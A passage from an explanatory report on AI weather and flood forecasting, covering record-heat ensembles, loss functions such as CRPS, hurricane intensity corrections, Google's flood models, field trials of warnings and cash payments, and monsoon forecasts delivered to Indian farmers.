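| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

When a record temperature is above every ensemble member's forecast, a forecaster who relies on the ensemble gets no warning of it. This happened far less often with the AI ensembles than with the uncorrected physics ensemble. The AI ensembles were slightly larger, with 56 and 64 members against 50, but that explains only a little of the gap. The corrected physics ensemble missed just as few records, partly because it forecast too many of them. Both AI ensembles had better Brier scores, which account for those false alarms.

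On 19 July 2022, during a European heatwave, London was hotter than any member of the physics ensemble had predicted 36 or 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one. For Brussels, the AI ensembles at first predicted temperatures that were too high, but corrected this as the day approached.

These results contradict the expectation that probabilistic AI models would fail in the same way. They don't show that AI models can extrapolate to any weather, because a local record may resemble conditions from other places in the model's training data.

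The study covers one year and one variable, and heat is a relatively easy extreme to predict because temperature varies smoothly from place to place. Its results also depend on judging the forecasts against HRES-fc0. ERA5 contained 622,799 record cases in 2022 and HRES-fc0 contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. When judged against ERA5, the AI ensembles lost most of their advantage, and at some lead times their Brier scores on records were worse than the physics ensemble's.

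Thermometers are the closest thing to ground truth here. At 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for record heat by 10% to 19% at lead times of about three days. But 50% to 52% of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble. Some of these misses are probably due to the grid, because a single value for a whole cell cannot capture its hottest spot. A local correction might give people in that spot the more accurate forecast they need.

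### Changing the loss function

Subich and colleagues kept GraphCast's design and changed how training scores its errors. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

1 + s² − 2rs = (1 − s)² + 2s(1 − r).

The first part penalises a forecast for having the wrong spread. The second penalises it for poor correlation, but the factor s means that the model can also reduce this penalty by making its forecasts weaker. Subich and colleagues replaced that factor. For a single quantity, their version is

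(1 − s)² + 2 max(1, s²)(1 − r),

which is smallest at s = 1 whatever the correlation. Weakening the forecast no longer helps. They apply the formula separately to patterns of different sizes, so that a model cannot make up for missing small features by exaggerating large ones.

The finest detail that GraphCast represented realistically improved from 1,250 km to 160 km after about 26 days of computing time on a single graphics processor. The change also removed most of its tendency to make tropical cyclones too weak. Both versions predicted the position of Hurricane Ian in 2022 to within about 125 km five days ahead, but only the new version predicted a realistic strength for the hurricane.

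When r = 0.6, a forecast with realistic spread has a squared error 25% higher than the weakened forecast, so a buyer who looked only at squared error would reject the repaired model. Subich and colleagues warn against chasing scores and "confusing what's easy to calculate with what's truly important". They have not shown that the repaired model does better in conditions unlike its training data, and the model still gives a single forecast without a probability.

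### Training a model to give probabilities

WeatherNext 2 learns to produce an ensemble by minimising the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For an observed value y it is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. In words, it is the average distance between the members and the observation, minus half the average distance between pairs of members. Lower is better.

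Suppose tomorrow will be either 32°C or 40°C, with equal chances. An ensemble with every member at 36°C has a CRPS of 4 whichever happens. If half the members are at 32°C and half at 40°C, the average distance from the observation is still 4, but CRPS subtracts half the average distance between two random draws from the ensemble, which is also 4, so the score is 4 − 2 = 2. The squared error of the mean is 16 for both ensembles, so it cannot distinguish the forecast that includes the dangerous day from the one that leaves it out.

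On average, a forecaster gets the best CRPS by giving the true probabilities. Statisticians call scores with this property proper.

GenCast uses another method, diffusion. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a plausible state of the atmosphere remains, given the recent weather. Different noise produces a different ensemble member. GenCast is trained to minimise the squared error of the noise removal. The same formula blurs GraphCast's forecasts, but it causes little blurring in GenCast because each finished forecast is one possible outcome rather than an average of them all.

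Neither method adds extreme events to the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding them from physics-based simulations, and cite an experiment in which an earlier AI model predicted tropical cyclones much better when its training data included strong ones. A lack of extreme examples can therefore also make predictions worse, at least for cyclones.

### Scoring extremes without rewarding false alarms

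Scoring catastrophic events separately would have exposed the flaw in flood model A, but developers who then optimise that score can end up with a model that predicts such events too often. A service judged only on days when a record was broken can do well by forecasting a record every day, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma.

Wessel et al. and Van Velthoven et al. avoid this problem with a threshold-weighted CRPS. They set a threshold in advance, such as the old record, and replace every lower value with the threshold, in both the forecast and the observation. If the record is 38°C, forecasts of 30°C and 34°C count as the same. All days stay in the average, so a forecast that gives a high probability of a record on an ordinary day still gets a worse score.

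Van Velthoven and colleagues used this score to evaluate four AI ensembles for 2022, treating ERA5 as the truth. In forecasts two days ahead, all four scored 18% to 34% better than the physics ensemble on record heat, and they also scored better on record cold. On record wind, three scored better than the physics ensemble, while the fourth, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse.

A good score of this kind may not show how well a model forecasts the records themselves. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain on heat two days ahead came from cases where no record was broken. When records were broken, its score was almost the same as the physics ensemble's. Fewer false alarms are a benefit, but anyone checking whether the model will miss the next deadly heatwave has to look at the two kinds of case separately. Van Velthoven and colleagues found only 28 cases for the most extreme heat threshold,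 some of them probably from the same heatwave.

The threshold-weighted score does not measure the consequences of a particular decision either. Forecasters can choose a model to suit such a decision, as they did for India's monsoon forecasts for farmers.

### Hurricanes in 2026

The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in its operations in June 2025. Its operations chief, Dan Brown, told AFP that in 2026 the center added Google DeepMind's model to some of the combined forecasts that guide its specialists on a storm's track and intensity (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026).

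Hurricane Isaias reached land near Destin, Florida, in early October as a Category 2 storm. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models had first pointed to south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. One storm is weak evidence, but *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind's track forecasts for the season up to 10 September were also more accurate on average than the official ones across the Atlantic and Pacific basins. eNCA cites a DeepMind paper which found that the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. An extra day could let officials order an evacuation sooner, though accuracy alone does not show that they do.

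Forecasters still decide how much weight to give each model. Brown also warned, eNCA reports, that a single model's forecast of a storm's track or intensity can change drastically from one run to the next. Specialists use live aircraft and satellite data to judge a storm's current structure.

AI models have had more difficulty forecasting a hurricane's intensity than its track. Smoothing in the forecasts preserves the large-scale winds that steer the storm but weakens its strongest winds, which blow in a small area near the centre. *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark that used storms from 2023, found that AI models forecast tracks skilfully but did not produce realistic intensities without further correction or special training.

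Ensembles have not completely solved this. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted positions better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but its peak winds were still too weak. For storms of 2021 to 2023, GenCast had a better CRPS around cyclones than another AI model, FourCastNet 3, but underestimated peak winds by more in forecasts up to about six days ahead. CRPS is also a proxy, and a model can improve its score without getting better at predicting the winds that destroy houses.

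Part of the error comes from ERA5, the data the models are trained to reproduce. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, so even a model that reproduced it perfectly would make them too weak. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts the output of AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, with a correction trained on a separate record of observed storm intensities. Claude Fable 5, an AI coding agent, built the correction in a few hours under the direction of one scientist.

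The table gives average errors, in knots, in forecasts of maximum wind speed made from 12 hours to seven days ahead for storms in 2025. Rapid intensification means a rise of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. The official forecasts cover only the North Atlantic and East Pacific, so all the figures are for those basins.

| Forecast | Error, all cases | Error, rapid intensification | Average bias, rapid intensification |
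|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS, uncorrected | 35.3 | 71.1 | −71.1 |
| AIFS-TC, corrected | 11.0 | 20.9 | −19.5 |
| Google's FNV3 | 10.7 | 23.8 | −23.0 |
| Official forecast | 10.7 | 20.1 | −19.7 |

The correction removes more than two-thirds of the error and makes an ordinary AI weather model about as accurate as the best available forecasts. The differences among the last three rows are small enough to be due to chance. During rapid intensification, all three wind forecasts are still about 20 knots too low, roughly the width of a hurricane category. A town that prepares for winds of 90 knots, a Category 2 storm, could face 110 knots, a Category 3, with little time to evacuate.

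## Flood forecasts and the people who must act on them

Flood models start from weather forecasts, so they can inherit the weaknesses of AI weather models. The river model behind Flood Hub, Google's public flood-forecasting service, now uses GraphCast, whose training on squared error makes its forecasts too smooth. *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026) says that Google forecasts river floods up to seven days ahead in about 150 countries with more than two billion people, and urban flash floods up to 24 hours ahead.

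The Global Disaster Preparedness Center's webinar series *Reaching the Last Mile* (2026) discusses 15 community studies in 14 countries. Its message is that "coverage does not guarantee protection." People in a covered area may never receive a warning, or may not understand it or act on it.

### What the river model predicts

The model predicts each day's average flow at a point on a river. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) explains that the second version combines a year of past weather with a seven-day forecast and 92 fixed features of the land upstream, such as slope and soil. Google trained it on records from river gauges.

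Its main score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE:

NSE = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the observed flow and its average).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the river's average flow scores 0. On gauged rivers, where the model had trained on local records from other years, its median score was 0.83 for the current day and 0.64 seven days ahead. On rivers without local training records, its median score seven days ahead was 0.48.

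Google's main claim is that the new version extends reliable forecasts by six days on gauged rivers and one day on ungauged ones. The six-day figure means that a statistical test did not show the new version's six-day forecasts on gauged rivers to be worse than the old version's estimates for the current day. Six days is a large gain, but the places with the least warning infrastructure are more likely to see the one-day gain.

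None of these scores is specific to floods. In the public review of *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, the hydrologists Oliver Konold and Karsten Schulz point out that the paper reports no errors for flood peaks and no measure of missed floods or false alarms. In its 2024 paper on the previous version, Google did test predictions of rare high flows, including those expected once in ten years.

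The omission matters because NSE is based on squared error, so it also rewards forecasts that vary too little. Suppose a forecast has the right average and a correlation of 0.8 with the observed flow. It scores 0.60 if it varies as much as the river does, and 0.64 if it varies 20% less and so tends to understate floods. Adding GraphCast improved the river model's correlation but reduced its variation. Better correlation may mean better timing of flood peaks, which would help people prepare. But Konold and Schulz warn that too little variation means underestimated peaks, at the same long lead times where Google reports the greatest gains.

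### Flash floods and labels from the news

Flash floods typically begin within six hours of heavy rain and can occur far from any gauge. Zlydenko and Cohen (2026), in *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*, cite an estimate that flash floods cause about 85% of flood deaths. Because gauge records were lacking, Google used its Gemini model to extract the places and times of past floods from news reports, then trained a separate model on this data. The new model estimates the probability of a flash flood within the next 24 hours for each 20 by 20 km square.

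According to heise online's *Groundsource*, the news reports yielded records of 2.6 million floods. In manual checks, 60% of the extracted events had exactly the right place and time, and 82% were accurate enough for practical analysis. But a flood that no journalist reported is missing from the data, just as if it had never happened. The model could learn that places with little press coverage seldom flood, which is the kind of error Haas warned about. Google reduces this risk by limiting the model to areas with more than about 100 people per square kilometre, where there is more news coverage, but people elsewhere get no forecast.

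Zlydenko and Cohen scored the US National Weather Service's flash-flood warnings on the same grid as Google's model. The warnings caught 22% of the floods in an international disaster database, and 44% of the warnings matched a flood in the news data. The 44% is probably too low, because Google audited its own model and found that many apparent false alarms were real floods missing from the data. Google's model achieves similar results in many of the countries where floods are most frequent. That is impressive for countries without weather radar, but the model still misses most major floods. Even a correct alert covers 400 square kilometres, so residents cannot tell from it whether their own street is in danger.

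### From a forecast to a safe person

For a forecast to protect someone, the model must detect the flood and the warning must reach that person, who must then understand it, believe it and act on it in time. Suppose a model detects 90% of floods, and the warning reaches 60% of the people at risk. Of those, 80% understand and believe it, and half of these act. The share of people protected is

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.216,

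or about 22%. The table shows how much one improvement at a time would help.

| Change | People protected | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | – |
| Detection rises from 0.9 to 0.95 | 22.8% | 1.2 |
| Detection becomes perfect | 24.0% | 2.4 |
| Action rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | 25.9% | 4.3 |
| Receipt rises from 0.6 to 0.8 | 28.8% | 7.2 |

Even with perfect detection, 76% of people would remain unprotected, but a developer who saw only the detection rate would think the system was nearly finished.

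If detection were 0.22, Google's estimate for American flash-flood warnings, forecasting would be the best step to improve. Only about 5% of people would be protected. Doubling detection would add 5 percentage points, while raising receipt to 0.8 would add less than 2. The steps also affect one another, since people are more likely to believe a system with few false alarms, and an extra day of warning gives them more time to act. A better model may therefore help more than the table suggests, but its NSE does not measure how much more.

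### Volunteers in Bihar

A field experiment in Bihar, a flood-prone state in India, tests the effect of getting the same forecast to more people. In a 2019 survey of 81 flood-affected villages there, only about one in five respondents used a smartphone, according to J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India*. Google's phone alerts could not reach the others directly.

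*Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool* (Jagnani and Pande, 2025) describes a trial in 319 panchayats, local councils that each serve two to five villages. The trial randomly assigned 160 of them to have trained, paid volunteers who pass on Google's alerts by loudspeaker, phone and door-to-door visits. In the 159 control panchayats, the alerts go out only on Android phones. The planned outcomes include who received an alert, what people did before and after the flood, and income, health and deaths.

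The fullest results are in *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes in Bihar* (2025) by IDinsight, a research organisation that surveyed 5,582 households after the 2023 floods. The table compares households in volunteer areas with control households.

| Difference in volunteer areas | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra alerts per household | 2.40 | 3.52 |
| More likely to receive any alert | 26% | 71% |
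| More likely to receive an alert before the water | 45% | 83% |
| More likely to trust the alerts completely | 56% | 91% |

The percentages are relative increases, and IDinsight does not give the shares of households they are based on. But it reports that the extra alerts represented increases of 294% and 503%, which implies that control households averaged fewer than one alert a season.

The volunteers also seem to have prompted more people to act. J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia* reports that inland households in volunteer areas were 42.8% more likely than inland control households to take protective action before a flood. People who live beside the river may depend less on alerts. In Jagnani and Pande's *Including vulnerable communities in extreme weather early warning systems*, a villager who got no warning in 2022 says, "The river herself tells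 us when she is coming."

Households in volunteer areas spent 6,890 rupees less on treating illness and 1,730 rupees less on treating injuries, which IDinsight reports as falls of 36% and 9%. Both percentages imply the same starting figure of about 19,400 rupees, so they may be shares of total medical spending rather than of spending on illness and injuries separately. Among households with the worst flooding, those in volunteer areas scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on an index of economic well-being, roughly the difference between the 50th and 56th percentiles. They were also less likely to take out loans, mortgage assets or cut back on essentials.

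Areas were assigned volunteers at random, so this is far better evidence of human benefit than any accuracy score. But IDinsight calls the results early, and surveyors reached only about 79% of the intended respondents. Jagnani and Pande listed the effect on lives as an open question after the first season, and the sample is probably too small to detect a change in deaths. Volunteers may also have helped in ways other than passing on alerts.

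Both groups had the same AI forecasts, so the trial measures what the volunteers added. It cannot show whether people would have done worse with a conventional forecast or better with a more accurate one. The volunteers still needed a forecast to pass on, and Jagnani and Pande say satellite images of the flooding confirmed the alerts.

### Cash paid before a flood

People may believe a warning and still lack the money to act on it. Some aid agencies therefore pay people when the forecast probability of a flood passes a set threshold, much as the cost-loss rule recommends.

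Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Action for Floods*, studied a World Food Programme scheme in 300 villages in Bangladesh and 138 in Nepal. All the villages received a flood warning. Households received one payment, worth $41 in Bangladesh and $115 in Nepal. Villages were randomly assigned to receive the payments either within days of the flood trigger or at least a month after the peak. In Bangladesh, the early payments began two days before the flood peaked. In Nepal, they began two days after the peak, too late to pay for much preparation.

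Unsurprisingly, households that had received early cash were eating better a few weeks later than households in villages still waiting for theirs. Their food consumption scores were 2.4% higher, and they were 4.2 percentage points more likely to have an acceptable diet. Their symptoms of depression were also 0.10 standard deviations lower.

After the late payments, the two groups had similar food security and well-being, so the early group had gained some weeks of better meals without falling behind later. Christian and colleagues found no lasting differences in savings, assets or earnings. They say earlier research on early payments, for floods in Nigeria and drought in Niger, reported similar effects.

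The trial did not test the main risk of paying on a forecast, which is that the flood may not come, because floods followed the trigger in both countries. The agency had also chosen the recipients in both groups beforehand. The forecasts came from GloFAS, a conventional European system, and from Bangladesh's national service, so the results are weak evidence about AI.

A larger trial could separate the effect of a warning from the effect of money. Rest of World reports that the charity GiveDirectly planned it for 2026 in northern Bangladesh, with more than 100,000 families and some funding from Google's philanthropic arm. Some families would get $85 before a flood, and others would get the same amount afterwards. A third group would get only a warning, and a fourth would get nothing.

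Paying people before a flood is much less practical for flash floods. Shampa, Haque and colleagues (2026) say in *When Warnings Fall Short* that forecast-based payments take seven to nine days to activate, while flash floods develop in hours. Google's 24-hour urban forecasts give far too little notice for such payments, and its seven-day river forecasts give barely enough.

### Central Texas, July 2025

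Floods in central Texas killed more than 130 people on 4 July 2025, most of them in Kerr County, according to KERA News' *Report heading to Texas leaders cites Camp Mystic emergency planning failures* (2026). The National Weather Service had issued a flood watch for the county the day before, and sent increasingly urgent warnings from 1:14 a.m. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that the county's emergency management coordinator woke around 5:30 a.m., more than four hours after the first warning, when his counterpart in the city of Kerrville phoned his wife. The coordinator and the county judge, the county's chief elected official, told legislators they'd had no idea what was coming.

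Twenty-five of the dead were children at Camp Mystic, a summer camp on the Guadalupe River. The Texas Legislature published the state's findings in its *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026). Investigators found that camp officials had ample time to evacuate, the Miami Herald reports. Legislators heard that the camp's emergency plan "may as well have been no plan at all", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Counsellors could not reach the camp's owners during the flood. Legislators say that new laws address every deficiency the investigators found except this communication failure, which they have promised to address in the session that begins in January 2027.

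The Weather Service issued the warnings, and the investigators do not allege any fault by AI. Most of the failures they describe were failures to receive the warnings or act on them. Under a recall score like the one Google used, this flood would probably count as a success because a warning went out.

The warnings may not have been clear enough, though. Kerr County Lead, a local news outlet, argues that the storm exceeded what the warning system was designed to handle, and that people could hardly tell a catastrophic alert from a routine one. If so, some people may have received a warning without understanding how serious it was.

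### Alerts written by AI

AI might help write clearer warnings. In *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, Bittle (2026) reports that emergency managers tend to use jargon and leave out information, and that companies now sell AI tools to help them. Most emergency agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, but experts think many staff already use it.

After Hurricane Isaias reached land in October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama used a chatbot to make a graphic showing where high winds might threaten the coast. Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama, told Bittle that the official wanted people to focus on the risk. The chatbot produced the graphic he asked for, but it was inaccurate. It reached the public without anyone testing whether it would help or mislead people.

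In *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience*, Lim (2026) proposes that agencies judge warning systems by how many people take protective action and how long they take to respond, rather than by the number of alerts delivered. Lim's system, Climate RADAR, uses a language model to turn a general alert into advice for a particular person, in several languages. It refers uncertain cases to a human official.

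Lim reports more protective action and shorter delays with Climate RADAR, based on simulations and two tests on real people, a study with 52 participants and a pilot with a local government. In a simulation of ordinary text alerts, only 42% of participants followed the advice within 20 minutes. In the study, people who got Climate RADAR's advice rated their mental workload at 41 on a standard 100-point scale, compared with 59 for those who got general alerts. In the pilot, the system cut duplicate assignments of volunteers by 26%.

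These results suggest that AI-written advice can be easier to use, but they are much weaker evidence than the Bihar trial about what families do when a flood is coming. The case for AI translation is weaker still. Lim found that older people and people with limited language skills were less likely to follow alerts, which shows a need for plain wording and translation but not whether AI translations are safe.

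Protective action and response delay are much closer to the human outcome than the number of alerts delivered, but they are still proxies. An agency could improve both by exaggerating every threat, until people stopped believing it. The agency would also need to count false alarms and injuries among people who hurried to respond. Most of the injuries in Istanbul's 2025 earthquake came from panic.

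### Who answers for the later steps

Forecasters can object that they don't control most of this. A hydrologist cannot write a camp's evacuation plan or make a county official wake up. Outcomes are also a poor guide for improving a model, because people may die after an excellent forecast or escape by luck after a bad one. A developer who compared two models by counting deaths in a few floods would learn very little about which was better.

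These are good reasons not to blame forecasters for every death and to keep scoring forecasts separately, but they don't justify ignoring the later steps, which forecasters influence. A model's developers help decide how early a warning comes, how large an area it covers and how often it is wrong. They can also find out what users need before deciding what to predict.

Google's responsibility goes further because it delivers warnings as well as forecasts. A reviewer of *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* notes that an earlier Google paper listed alert distribution as one of the four parts of its flood system, whereas the new paper evaluates only river-flow predictions. Matias and Brandt say Google's vision is that "no one should be surprised by a natural disaster", but river-flow scores don't measure progress toward that goal.

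In the Bihar trial, Google supplied the forecasts, a local organisation trained the volunteers, and outside economists measured what happened to the villagers, which is a practical way to divide the work. Google could add scores for flood peaks, missed floods and false alarms without waiting for another trial. Konold and Schulz say most of the analyses they suggest appear feasible with data and tools Google has already released.

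## Monsoon forecasts chosen for farmers' decisions

Konold and Schulz wanted Google to score its river model on floods as well as on ordinary flow. Researchers working with India's agriculture ministry took a similar approach to monsoon forecasts. They started from a decision farmers have to make, scored existing AI weather models on the event that matters most to that decision, and then used two of those models in forecasts for 38 million farmers.

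### Why the local start of the rains matters

Much of India's farming depends on one rainy season of about four months. A farmer who sows after the first good rain may lose the crop if a long dry spell follows, while one who waits for certainty gives up part of the growing season. The expected start of the rains also affects which crops to plant and how much to spend on them. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024) compared district harvests with rainfall from 2001 to 2018. When the rains started about a week and a half later than usual (one standard deviation), rice yields were 1.6% lower and cotton yields 3.8% lower. An early start is therefore a reason to plant more cotton, which farmers grow to sell.

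The date has to be local to be useful. For years the India Meteorological Department (IMD) forecast the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at the southern tip of the country, and then tracked its progress northwards. Burlig and colleagues cite research that found almost no correlation between the date in Kerala and the start of the rains elsewhere in India.

A weather model's average error over the whole globe is a poor guide to how well it predicts the date the rains start, because a small error in rainfall can make it miss the start entirely. Suppose the rains count as having started once 40 mm falls in five days. If 10 mm falls each day and a model forecasts 7 mm, it is wrong by only 3 mm a day, but its five-day total is 35 mm, so it fails to predict that the rains have started.

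### A benchmark built around planting

*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests how well models forecast the start of the rains itself. In decision-oriented benchmarking, researchers choose the event, baseline and scores to suit a particular decision.

Masiwal and colleagues began with an agronomic definition, in which the rains start on the first day of the first five-day wet spell after 1 April that brings at least as much rain as a typical wet spell in that place, provided that no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days. The dry-spell condition matters for seedlings, but applying it to a forecast means predicting rainfall for another 30 days. They replaced it with a simpler rule that counts only wet spells after 2 June, the median date of the monsoon's arrival in Kerala. This removes about 74% of false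 starts, but it also excludes genuine starts in May. The benchmark was designed for farmers, but it is still a proxy for what they need to know.

Farmers can do more with a few weeks' notice than with a few days', so the benchmark covers forecasts for 1 to 15 and 16 to 30 days ahead. The researchers started forecasts twice a week from early May until the rains came, as a working service would. False alarms are hard to detect in tests that instead begin a set number of days before a known event.

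The main scores were the average error in days, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. A forecast date counted as correct if it was within three days of the real one in the nearer window, or five days in the later one. A date ten days too early adds as much to the average error as one ten days too late, but the early date could lead a farmer to sow before a dry spell and lose the crop. The false-alarm rate helps expose such errors. The team also scored the probabilities from models that produce ensembles.

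The team used the IMD's rain gauges as ground truth. Most of the AI models had trained on ERA5 rainfall, which is too low in north-west India and too high in the south-east. The main results cover ten squares, each about 400 km wide, in states with over 200 million agricultural workers. The baseline was climatology, here the average monsoon start date in each square since 1901. The team also compared the models with the IFS, ECMWF's physics-based system.

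From 2019 to 2024, nearly all the models beat climatology in forecasts up to 15 days ahead, most of them by about two days. Beyond 15 days most were no better than climatology or were worse, though the IFS and GenCast kept an advantage for about three weeks. Six seasons were too few to establish a ranking, and no model was best on every score in every region. The researchers also ran the open models on the years 1965 to 1978, before those models' training data began. They then chose by elimination:

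| AI model | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AIFS | Chosen |
| NeuralGCM (part physics, part neural network) | Chosen |
| GenCast | Among the best, but about 100 times slower to run, so the team could not test it on enough years |
| FuXi | Rejected because it forecast no start at all in some summers |
| FuXi-S2S | Rejected because the team could not run it on current data |
| GraphCast | Rejected because it was worse than climatology beyond 15 days |

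GraphCast had beaten ECMWF's physics-based model on ordinary temperatures around the world, so someone choosing by global error might well have picked it. That mistake would have made little difference to forecasts up to two weeks ahead, where most of the models did about equally well. Practical limits also ruled out two models, including one of the most accurate. The team later suggested that when forecasters combine models, such a benchmark may be mainly useful for finding models with serious flaws rather than the best one.

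### Beating what farmers already know

In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in the benchmark's baseline. Climatology gives the same dates all season, but a farmer can see whether the rains have started. In one square in southern India, climatology gives a 9% chance that they will start in the week after 26 June. If they have not started by then, the chance is 42%. The figures differ because only about 21% of the original probability lies after 26 June, and 9% is roughly two-fifths of that. In general,

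P(starts this week, given no start yet) = P(starts this week) / P(no start yet).

Aitken and colleagues call this an evolving-expectations model. Even after they recalibrated NeuralGCM's probabilities, its forecasts had no consistent advantage over this model beyond the first week or two. Some of the skill in the original benchmark therefore came from using a baseline that contained less information than farmers have. If the ministry had sent out only the AI forecasts, farmers who took them at face value could have ended up with worse information than they already had.

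The solution was to blend the two sources. For each square, now about 200 km wide, the blend gives a probability that the rains will start in each of the next four weeks, or later. Its inputs are the evolving-expectations probabilities and the wettest five days and driest ten days that AIFS and NeuralGCM each forecast for each week. A standard statistical method, multinomial logistic regression, sets the weights by comparing past forecasts with rain-gauge records:

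log [P(starts in week j) / P(starts after week 4)] = a weighted sum of the inputs.

The weights differ by week, so a model's rainfall forecast can count for a lot one week ahead and very little four weeks ahead. A predicted wet spell also counts for more at a time of year when the rains usually last. The weighting let the team restore the rule about dry spells, although neither weather model can forecast rainfall that far ahead. They did not retrain either model or include the losses from farmers' mistakes in training.

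The blend was tested on each year from 2000 to 2024, with weights set using the other years. Its Brier score one week ahead was about 15% better than that of evolving expectations and 25% better than that of climatology. The advantage was smaller for forecasts further ahead but lasted out to four weeks. Both AI models had trained on many of the test years, so these results may overstate the blend's skill. On 1965 to 1978, which neither model had trained on, the advantage over evolving expectations was smaller and lasted out to three weeks.

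Because the blend gives probabilities, each farmer can apply their own decision threshold. Suppose waiting a week to sow would cost two neighbours $20 each in lost harvest. A failed sowing would cost the first $50 and the second, who would have to borrow to buy more seed, $200. The first should then wait only if the chance of a damaging dry spell is above 40%, and the second if it is above 10%. If the chance is 30%, the first should sow and the second should wait, so a single instruction to both would be wrong for one of them.

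### The forecasts of 2025

The ministry sent the blended forecasts by text message each week to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* (2025) says the organisation led the design of the messages and tested them with farmers. Farmers in focus groups did not think of rain in April or May as the monsoon, so the blended forecast counted wet spells only after the IMD had declared the monsoon's arrival in Kerala.

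The season was a good test because it was so unusual. The monsoon reached Kerala on 24 May, eight days early, but by 29 May it had stalled, and it did not move north again for more than two weeks. A farmer who took the early arrival as a signal to sow could have lost the crop. Masiwal and colleagues scored the two AI models separately, before blending:

| Score in 2025 | Climatology | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
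|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, 1–15 days ahead | 6 days | 2.3 days | 2.5 days |
| False-alarm rate, 1–15 days ahead | 17.5% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| Miss rate, 1–15 days ahead | 39% | 18.5% | 17% |
| Average error, 16–30 days ahead | 6 days | 6.8 days | 4.9 days |
| False-alarm rate, 16–30 days ahead | 28.6% | 34% | 29.9% |
| Miss rate, 16–30 days ahead | 17.6% | 23.9% | 11.8% |

Up to 15 days ahead, AIFS and NeuralGCM were both far better than climatology. At longer range, AIFS was worse than climatology on all three scores, and NeuralGCM was better on two. The blended forecasts that farmers received had a Brier score about 20% better than climatology's and also beat evolving expectations. The blended forecasts were about as accurate as in a typical year, so their large advantage over climatology came mainly from climatology's poor performance.

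Some forecasts came too late. The monsoon had passed the southernmost squares before the messages began. In seven other squares, rains that met the farming definition started before any forecast went out. Aitken and colleagues exclude forecasts sent after the rains had started from their scores, which is reasonable for judging the model, but farmers in those places got no useful notice.

The programme also avoided areas where long dry spells often follow the first rains, and areas where start dates vary widely within a square. Forecasts there would probably have been less reliable, but farmers who face frequent false starts may most need a warning.

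### Whether farmers gained

According to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, 31–52% of surveyed farmers adjusted their sowing and land preparation because of the forecasts. These figures are based on farmers' own reports and don't measure harvests or income. They also can't show how many farmers would have changed their plans anyway, because there is no comparison with similar farmers who got no forecast.

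Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate in economics who helped lead the research, estimates in the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* that such forecasts likely generate over $100 for farmers per dollar the government spends. Text messages cost so little that even a small average gain would produce a high ratio, but nobody appears to have measured the average gain among the 38 million farmers.

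The best evidence that such forecasts help comes from Burlig and colleagues' 2022 randomised trial in Telangana, a state in south-central India. They assigned 100 villages to receive a forecast, 50 to be offered insurance against a late monsoon, and 100 to a control group, with five to ten farmers taking part in each village. The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which uses a statistical method, not an AI weather model, to find signs of the coming monsoon in climate data from the preceding months. The forecast gives about 40 days' notice, and J-PAL reports that it would have been right in about 73% of the past fifty years.

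Before hearing the forecast, farmers showed when they expected the rains by spreading ten beans over a calendar. The forecast was for an average year, with rain starting between 11 and 19 June, then a dry spell, then continuous rain after 29 June. This was bad news for farmers who had expected an early start and good news for those who had expected a late one. The table compares each group with control farmers who had similar expectations. Welfare is an index of consumption, assets and savings, measured in standard deviations.

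| Farmer had expected | Land planted | Spending on inputs | Farm profit | Farm profit, farms without flood losses | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early start | −22% | −9% | −$401 | −$341 | +0.14 |
| An average start | −3% | −4% | −$119 | −$96 | 0.00 |
| A late start | +21% | +31% | −$65 | +$498 | +0.05 |

The forecast changed what farmers did. Those who had expected a late start planted more land, spent more and were 17 percentage points more likely to grow a cash crop such as cotton, while those who had expected an early start cut back. Insurance, by contrast, led farmers to invest more but did not help them match their investment to the season.

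The effect on income is much less clear. The forecast was right about the timing of the rains, but it did not cover the heavy floods that hit Telangana in July, when farmers who had invested more had more to lose. None of the profit changes in the table is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, including the $498 gain on farms without flood losses.

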